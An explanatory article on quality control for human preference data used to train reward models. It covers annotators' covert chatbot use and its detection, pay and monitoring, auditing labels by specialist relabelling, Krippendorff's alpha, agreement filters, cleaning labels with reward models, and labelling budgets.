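For preference labels, the overall pattern should include the choices themselves. Close pairs of answers are the most useful, because independent people often disagree on them and users of the same tool mostly won't. If independent annotators agree on 55% of close pairs, the chance that two of them match on at least 27 out of 30 is about one in 24,000. In a pool of 50 annotators, there is a 5% chance that any two will match this closely by luck. But a pool of 10,000 contains 50 million pairs of annotators, and if everyone labelled the same 30 comparisons, about 2,000 of those pairs would match that closely by luck.

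Two annotators with the same taste will also agree more often than chance predicts. A close match therefore justifies checking their answers to new gold questions and duplicate items, their timing and their written reasons, but it doesn't justify dismissing either of them.

### Pay, time and permitted use

"Alice", another trainer who spoke to *New Scientist*, said that companies wanting quality data should offer quality contracts. She described starvation wages for people who are struggling, and projects that end without warning. Two researchers who answered Velutharambath and colleagues' survey similarly said that AI use is less common when pay is fair, the task is meaningful and the time allowed is realistic.

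Neither source tested these opinions. IBTimes Australia mentions reported pay of over $50 an hour on some of OpenAI's projects, so low wages may not explain every case. Task length had no clear effect in Xu and Malkin's survey, where a ten-minute version on Prolific produced one suspected AI user in 50, but its effect may be different over a working day of difficult comparisons.

The contracts that Liu and colleagues analyse use bonuses to reward annotators for judging carefully. If an AI tool can pass the gold items without that effort, a higher bonus makes the tool more attractive. A project can instead pay for the time that careful reading takes and let annotators skip comparisons outside their expertise without losing money. That would remove some of the pressure that led Carol to a chatbot.

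Clear rules on permitted AI use would also help. About half of the 120 researchers who answered Velutharambath and colleagues' question on acceptable use said AI help may be partly acceptable in some situations, most often for polishing language. A preference project might allow a grammar checker for written reasons but forbid any tool that recommends an answer. It can also ask annotators to disclose AI use without penalty, and mark those labels in the dataset. Disclosure will be incomplete, however. Xu and Malkin promised participants that admitting AI use would not affect their pay. On MTurk, 39% admitted it, but nobody on Prolific did, not even the few suspected of using it.

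### False accusations and surveillance

Prolific's detector flagged all 125 test surveys that chatbots had completed and none of the 124 that people had completed. That result is still compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 2.4%. Suppose a project has 10,000 annotators and 8% of them use AI. A detector that flagged all 800 AI users and 2.4% of the other annotators would wrongly flag about 220 people, more than one in five of everyone it flagged.

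Human reviewers also make mistakes. Cox's sources mention repetitive words and heavy use of em dashes as warning signs, but some people write like that. Judging the overall pattern doesn't solve this, because someone with a formal style will show the same signs in every justification. People writing in a second language are at particular risk of being wrongly flagged if they make the choices themselves but use a translation tool for the wording.

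An accusation of AI use often costs the worker money. Of the 44 researchers who had seen AI use, 17 rejected submissions, 17 blocked workers and seven withheld payment. Velutharambath and colleagues warn that these penalties are based on unreliable signals. Rejections can also disqualify a worker from other projects. Someone with 100 approved tasks falls below a 98% approval threshold after three rejections. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, whether or not they suspected AI use.

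OpenAI's reviewers must not explain their suspicions, which makes AI use harder to hide but also gives an innocent annotator no specific evidence to respond to. One remedy is to let the accused annotator label a new batch under observation and explain a few of the choices. A second reviewer can then compare the results with the earlier work. This test is imperfect because people in Wu's experiment confidently justified choices they had not made.

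If the project removes someone's labels, it should train the reward model with and without them and compare the results. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison for crowdsourced data in general, because a filter may remove valid work and leave AI-written work in place.

Monitoring also intrudes on people who have done nothing wrong. Bob's employer used a tool that took screenshots at random, and reviewers could see his other browser tabs and the names of folders on his desktop. Keystroke logs can capture private messages or passwords if they record more than the labelling page. On projects where contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, screenshots create extra copies of users' personal information. Xu and Malkin recorded activity only on their survey page and told participants in advance what they would collect. A labelling project can do the same, and can delete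 the logs after the appeal period ends.

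## Auditing a finished dataset

An audit directly estimates how many labels in a finished dataset are wrong. Specialists relabel a random sample, and the auditor compares their choices with the recorded ones. Annotators' gold-item scores and agreement rates from the labelling stage do not provide this estimate directly. A developer who buys or downloads preference data can also run an audit, since it needs only the comparisons and their labels.

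### Relabelling a random sample

In the running example, 50 annotators labelled 200 comparisons each. Suppose specialists relabel 400 of these 10,000 comparisons and contradict 80 of the recorded labels. The estimated error rate is 20%, and the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{400}} \approx 0.039$$

or about four points either way. The true rate in that example was 18%, well inside the interval. Halving the margin would take 1,600 comparisons.

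The auditor has to sample at random across the whole dataset, rather than take all 400 labels from two annotators. If 40 annotators err 10% of the time and ten click at random, an error estimate from two annotators would usually be near 10%, but about a third of the time it would be near 30%.

Many published audits are too small. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych found that the median sample was 200 items and that no publication gave a statistical reason for its sample size. They advise inspecting at least 500 items, enough to estimate a 5% error rate to within about two percentage points.

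A larger sample does not correct for lenient inspectors. The team that built TACRED, a dataset for classifying relations in text, inspected 300 items and estimated an error rate of about 6.7%. Another team later inspected every item and found an error rate of 23.9%. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because a random sample with the first team's result would put the true rate between roughly 4% and 10%. The two teams probably applied different standards.

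The specialists should work blind, like the experts who label gold items. The auditor hides the label, the annotator's identity and any filter's result, and shuffles the positions of the two answers. The annotators for *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), which corrected two logic datasets, did not see the outputs of the models under test, so those outputs could not bias them towards one model's reasoning.

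Specialists make mistakes too. If they are right 95% of the time and the annotators 80%, they will contradict 23% of the labels, although the true error rate is 20%. If two specialists label each comparison independently, the estimate falls to 20.2% on the comparisons where they agree. They will still disagree on about one comparison in ten. A third specialist can settle those cases or mark them as having no clear answer. Dropping them without reporting it would probably make the dataset look better than it is, since annotators are likely to err on the same comparisons.

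### Finding where the errors are

If 1,000 of the 10,000 comparisons concern tax, a random sample of 400 will contain only about 40 of them, and the margin of error for tax will be at least 12 points. The auditor can instead draw 200 tax comparisons and 200 others. Suppose the error rates are 35% for tax and 18% for the others. The rate for the whole dataset is then 0.1 × 35% + 0.9 × 18%, or 19.7%, not the simple average of 26.5%. This design narrows the margin for tax to under seven points and widens the overall margin from about four points to five.

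Specialists should also record how clear each choice was, which helps to explain a gap between the audit and the gold scores. Suppose annotators scored 95% on gold items but only 80% in the audit, and close pairs make up two fifths of the data. If they were right on 93% of the clear pairs and 60% of the close ones, they treated the gold items like the rest, but the gold set contained only easy pairs. If accuracy was instead about 80% on both clear and close pairs, the annotators probably treated the gold items differently.

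The auditor can also check whether gold scores predict accuracy on ordinary work. Splitting the annotators in half by gold score gives about 200 audited labels in each half. A difference of less than eight percentage points between the halves' error rates could easily be due to chance.

### Testing each filter

To test whether its filters helped, the team trains one reward model on all the labels, one for each filter applied alone, and one with all the filters applied together. For each filter, it also trains a control model after removing labels at random. The team then checks how well each model predicts the specialists' choices on comparisons that were not used to train the models or set the filters.

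Detecting a small gain in accuracy requires a large test set. Suppose a filter raises reward model accuracy from 70% to 72%, and the models trained with and without it pick different answers in 10% of comparisons. With 400 test comparisons, the standard error of the difference is 1.6 points. Distinguishing a two-point gain from chance requires nearly 1,000 comparisons. Specialists need to label only the roughly 100 where the models disagree, because on the rest both models are right or both are wrong.

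### Krippendorff's alpha

Published datasets report agreement between annotators far more often than an error rate. The simplest measure is the share of labels that match, but some matches are luck. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D_o is the share of label pairs on the same item that disagree, and D_e is the share that would disagree if someone shuffled all the labels among the items. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. With an adjustment for uneven numbers of labels, it also works when some are missing. Here, three annotators choose the left or right answer in six comparisons:

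| Comparison | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Disagreeing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | Left | Left | 0 of 3 |
| 2 | Left | Left | Left | 0 of 3 |
| 3 | Right | Right | Right | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | Right | Right | Left | 2 of 3 |
| 5 | Right | Right | Right | 0 of 3 |
| 6 | Left | Left | Right | 2 of 3 |

Four of the 18 pairs disagree, so D_o is 0.222. The table contains 18 labels, nine left and nine right. Of the 153 possible pairs of these labels, 81 differ, so D_e is 0.529. Alpha is 1 − 0.222/0.529, or 0.58.

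Now suppose the annotators choose left 16 times and right twice, with the two right choices in different comparisons. They still match on 78% of pairs, but D_e falls to 0.21 and alpha to −0.06, because annotators who nearly always choose left would match that often by chance.

The way a project codes preference labels affects alpha. If it records "left" and "right" and shuffles the positions, both labels are about equally common, and 78% agreement gives an alpha of about 0.56. If it records the same choices as "newer model" and "older model", and the newer model receives 80% of the labels, alpha is only 0.31.

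Krippendorff considers an alpha of at least 0.8 reliable and one between 0.667 and 0.8 good enough only for tentative conclusions. Klie and colleagues point out that such limits are arbitrary. On two-way choices, two independent annotators who are each right 90% of the time have an alpha of about 0.64, which is below the lower limit.

High agreement does not guarantee accuracy either. The table compares two groups of three annotators on pairs where the longer answer is better 60% of the time:

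| Group | Alpha | Each annotator is right | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pick the longer answer | 1.00 | 60% | 60% |
| Judge carefully and independently | 0.25 | 75% | 84% |

A project that chose between these groups by alpha would keep the wrong one.

### A filter that selects for agreement

*Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback* (Hirakawa, Wada and colleagues, 2026) used crowdworkers to rate images that show how a garment would look on a person. They rated each image as unnatural, slightly unnatural but acceptable, or natural. The workers rated single images rather than comparing them, but the filtering raises the same problem.

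Each questionnaire had 50 tasks, including five dummy tasks with obvious answers. The researchers removed annotators who failed the dummy tasks, gave the same answer on more than 80% of tasks or contradicted the majority on more than 60%. They then dropped questionnaires with an alpha of 0.4 or less.

| Stage | Annotations left |
|---|---|
| Collected | 1,149,144 |
| After removing annotators | 480,412 |
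| After dropping questionnaires | 431,800 |

Average alpha rose from 0.286 to 0.550. As in *HelpSteer2*, part of the rise comes from selecting for agreement. For example, if every retained questionnaire scores above 0.4, the average must too. (The paper reports that only 94.5% of the retained questionnaires exceed 0.4, although its rule should have removed the rest.) The questionnaire rule removed only a tenth of the remaining annotations, so the rules for removing annotators probably account for most of the rise.

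The dummy tasks are the best evidence that the filters caught careless people, because their correct answers did not depend on the other annotators. Someone guessing among three options would get all five right only one time in 243. But if one miss meant failing, the test would also have removed 23% of annotators who get each dummy task right 95% of the time. An annotator who looks carefully at every image could also break the majority rule by having stricter standards and often answering "unnatural" where most people say "slightly unnatural".

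The paper reports only the combined effect of the three rules on annotators. To separate real improvement from selection, a project can apply its agreement rules to half of each annotator's tasks and calculate alpha on the other half. It should also report alpha after filtering with the dummy tasks alone.

Hirakawa and colleagues tested their scoring model on images from the same filtered dataset. Its scores correlated at 0.70 with the average ratings from half of the annotators, compared with 0.76 between the two halves. Both figures come from annotators who had passed an agreement filter, so shoppers in general may be harder to predict.

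Yu and colleagues' MTurk study, which removed workers until alpha reached 0.6, has the same weakness. It collected five labels per tweet and kept an average of 2.5. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives outsiders more information. They report a kappa of 0.67 when annotators first judged whether answers followed instructions, and 0.87 in a later cross-check. They also report keeping only the 71.2% of preferences that two annotators both confirmed. The first kappa better indicates how difficult the task is because it was measured before that selection.

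### Cleaning with reward models

Relabelling a whole dataset is too expensive for most projects, so researchers have used reward models to look for bad labels. Two studies from 2024 established this approach.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order. For every comparison, they averaged the score gap between the chosen and the rejected answer:

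$$\hat{\mu}_i = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}\big[r_m(\text{chosen}_i) - r_m(\text{rejected}_i)\big]$$

About 25% of comparisons had a negative average gap, meaning the models tended to favour the rejected answer even though they had trained on the opposite label. The researchers also had GPT-4 label the validation set. It agreed with the recorded label in 95.6% of the 500 comparisons with the highest gaps and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. Reward models trained only on the tenth of the training data with the lowest gaps, or only on the next tenth, did worse than random guessing on validation data. Reversing those labels before training improved the results in both cases.

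The 25% of labels with a negative gap are not necessarily errors. If 75% of careful people preferred one answer in every pair and the models learned which, a quarter of the labels would have a negative gap even if nobody made a mistake. The result for the lowest tenths also follows partly from how those labels were selected, because a model trained on labels that contradict the general pattern learns the opposite pattern, whether the labels are errors or minority opinions.

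*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) checked the labels in HH-RLHF against eight published reward models, to make it less likely that the judges had absorbed the dataset's errors. All eight disagreed with 7% of the labels, and only one to three agreed with another 19%. Three people then relabelled 160 comparisons, with the extra options "both are good" and "both are bad". Among the cases where every reward model and most of these people disagreed with the original label, the researchers attributed 64% to plain mislabelling. In the harmlessness data, both answers were often bad, so the original annotators had to make a choice that meant little.

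The researchers reversed the labels that no reward model supported. They removed harmlessness comparisons whose labels had the support of one to three models, and kept the rest to preserve differences in taste. On 100 prompts, GPT-4o rated a model trained on the cleaned data at least as good as one trained on the original data 77% of the time. This figure includes ties, so two equally good models would also score above 50%.

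Accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%, but the researchers tested each model on a different test set and had cleaned the second one. If cleaning reversed 7% of the test labels, and the original model had disagreed with all of those labels before cleaning, its accuracy would rise from 72% to 79% without any change to the model.

### The circularity problem

Reward models learn from preference labels, many of them human, so they can share the biases of the annotators whose labels they are used to check. A committee of models offers limited protection against this if its members learned from similar data.

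Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 comparisons in which a short answer is better than a long, impressive one. Annotators choose correctly in 80% of them, but a committee of reward models prefers the long answer in 70%. If their errors are independent, the committee contradicts 620 labels, of which 560 are correct. Reversing all 620 makes every label match the committee's choice, so accuracy drops from 80% to 30%. Removing them instead leaves 380 labels, of which 63% are correct. Either change would look like an improvement on a test set cleaned by the same committee.

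Specialists can relabel a random sample of the flagged comparisons, mixed with unflagged ones, without knowing which are which. This shows how many flags are right and how many errors the models missed. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) used a similar check for language models' preferences between grammar corrections. The project had kept only pairs on which three models agreed, and four people judged 50 of the kept pairs and 50 of the discarded ones. Where the four reached a consensus, it matched 77.4% of the kept labels and 57.9% of the discarded ones. These percentages are consistent with 24 of 31 pairs and 11 of 19, which are too few to rule out chance as the reason for the difference.

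### What later cleaning studies found

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. The most consistent method removed every label that at least four of six reward models disagreed with. It raised the average score of the trained model's answers on all four datasets. Reversing the same labels instead of removing them worked much worse. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the average score was 6.3 without cleaning, 8.5 with removal and 3.2 with reversal.

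Of the 13 methods, 8 gave a lower average score than no cleaning on HelpSteer2, and 10 did on UltraFeedback. Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 comparisons that the committee had rejected and found many poor prompts, such as simple greetings or vague questions. Some of the labels were correct, which helps explain why reversing them failed. The scores came from another reward model, so removal may have succeeded partly because reward models score responses similarly. The researchers acknowledge that without a ground truth they can't tell how many good labels each method discards.

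*Skywork-Reward-V2* relabelled its human-verified comparisons in several ways and measured agreement with the original labels. It reports that language models working with human guidance matched 87% of the labels on objective tasks and 77% on subjective ones, and did better than people working without language models. The original annotators had also used language models on objective items, so the comparison may favour methods that use them.

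*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding labels that conflict with those on similar prompts. It shows a language model one labelled item as an example and measures how this changes the probability the model assigns to the recorded response or choice on another. In HelpSteer2, the method led to 70 suspicious pairs of ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed a contradiction in 18 of them, compared with four of 70 randomly chosen control pairs. The method therefore found more contradictions than random selection did, but this depends on Gemini's judgment of what counts as a contradiction.

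Song and colleagues then repaired or removed the flagged labels in HH-RLHF and retrained. They report that accuracy rose by only 0.5 to 0.6% overall, and by 3.1 to 3.5% on the test labels they had corrected. They exempted unusual prompts from deletion, a sensible precaution for any such filter, because a label with no close neighbours is hard to check and may be the dataset's only one on its subject.

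A project can also use a model to select which labels people should recheck. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* recommends first using a small calibration set to test whether the model tends to flag correct items.

### A budget of 10,000 labels

Suppose a project can pay for 10,000 labels from annotators who are right 80% of the time and err independently. It can label 10,000 comparisons once each, or label about 3,333 comparisons three times each and take the majority vote, which is right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2).

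An auditor can also collect two labels for each comparison and add a third only when they differ. This gives the same result as a majority vote of three labels, because a third label cannot overrule two that agree. Two annotators agree 68% of the time, so each comparison takes 2.32 labels on average.

A rough way to compare these plans is to compute n(2q − 1)², where n is the number of comparisons and q is the accuracy of their final labels. The result is an estimate of how many error-free labels would be equally useful for training.

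| Plan | Comparisons | Accuracy | Wrong final labels | Worth in error-free labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label each | 10,000 | 80% | 2,000 | 3,600 |
| Three labels each | 3,333 | 89.6% | 347 | 2,090 |
| Two labels, and a third if they differ | 4,310 | 89.6% | 448 | 2,700 |

By this measure, collecting one label per comparison is best for training at any annotator accuracy above 50%. Three labels are better when comparisons are scarce or expensive to produce, or when every answer has to be right, as in a test set. But if all annotators err on the same fifth of the comparisons, the majority vote is still right only 80% of the time. A project also needs some comparisons labeled by more than one annotator to estimate reliability.

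If a budget covers 10,000 ordinary labels, quality checks can use a large part of it. Giving each of 50 annotators 20 gold items and 15 duplicates takes 1,750 labels. If a specialist's label costs three times as much as an ordinary one, having two specialists each relabel the same 400 comparisons costs as much as 2,400 ordinary labels. That leaves 5,850 labels for new comparisons.

The gold items are easy to justify. By the same measure, 9,000 labels at 81.6% accuracy are worth as much as the original 10,000 at 80%. Replacing three guessers among the 50 annotators early on would raise accuracy by at least that much.

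The audit takes almost a quarter of this budget and does not improve any labels by itself. For a dataset ten times larger, the same 400 comparisons would give almost the same margin of error for 2.4% of the budget. A small project could relabel 100 comparisons and accept a margin of eight points.

### What the documentation should state

An outsider can judge a preference dataset only if its documentation covers the following:

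- how many annotators took part, how the project chose and paid them, and how unevenly they shared the work
- the guidelines and the answer options, including whether annotators could choose a tie or reject both answers
- where the gold answers came from, how many each annotator saw, and the pass mark
- the rules on AI use
- the number of labels before and after each filter, with the agreement at each stage
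- how the project combined labels, along with the individual labels under anonymous identifiers
- the audited error rate, with the sample size, the margin of error and whether the specialists worked blind

Klie and colleagues checked how often publications that introduced text datasets reported such things:

| Reported in the publication | Share |
|---|---|
| Guidelines, annotation scheme or interface | 60% |
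| How the project combined labels | 54% |
| Agreement between annotators | 52% |
| Qualification test | 18% |
| Estimated error rate | 18% |
| Removal of poor annotators | 13% |
| Control questions with known answers | 9% |

About half of the publications that gave an agreement figure did not interpret it. Klie and colleagues rated quality management as subpar in around 30% of publications, often because the authors described little or none of it. Some of those authors may have run checks they did not report.

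The figures cover 298 publications, mostly from leading language-processing conferences, that used human annotators. The researchers collected the publications in November 2022, before most of today's preference datasets existed. A single expert classified every publication, in several passes, so the survey has no figure for agreement between classifiers.
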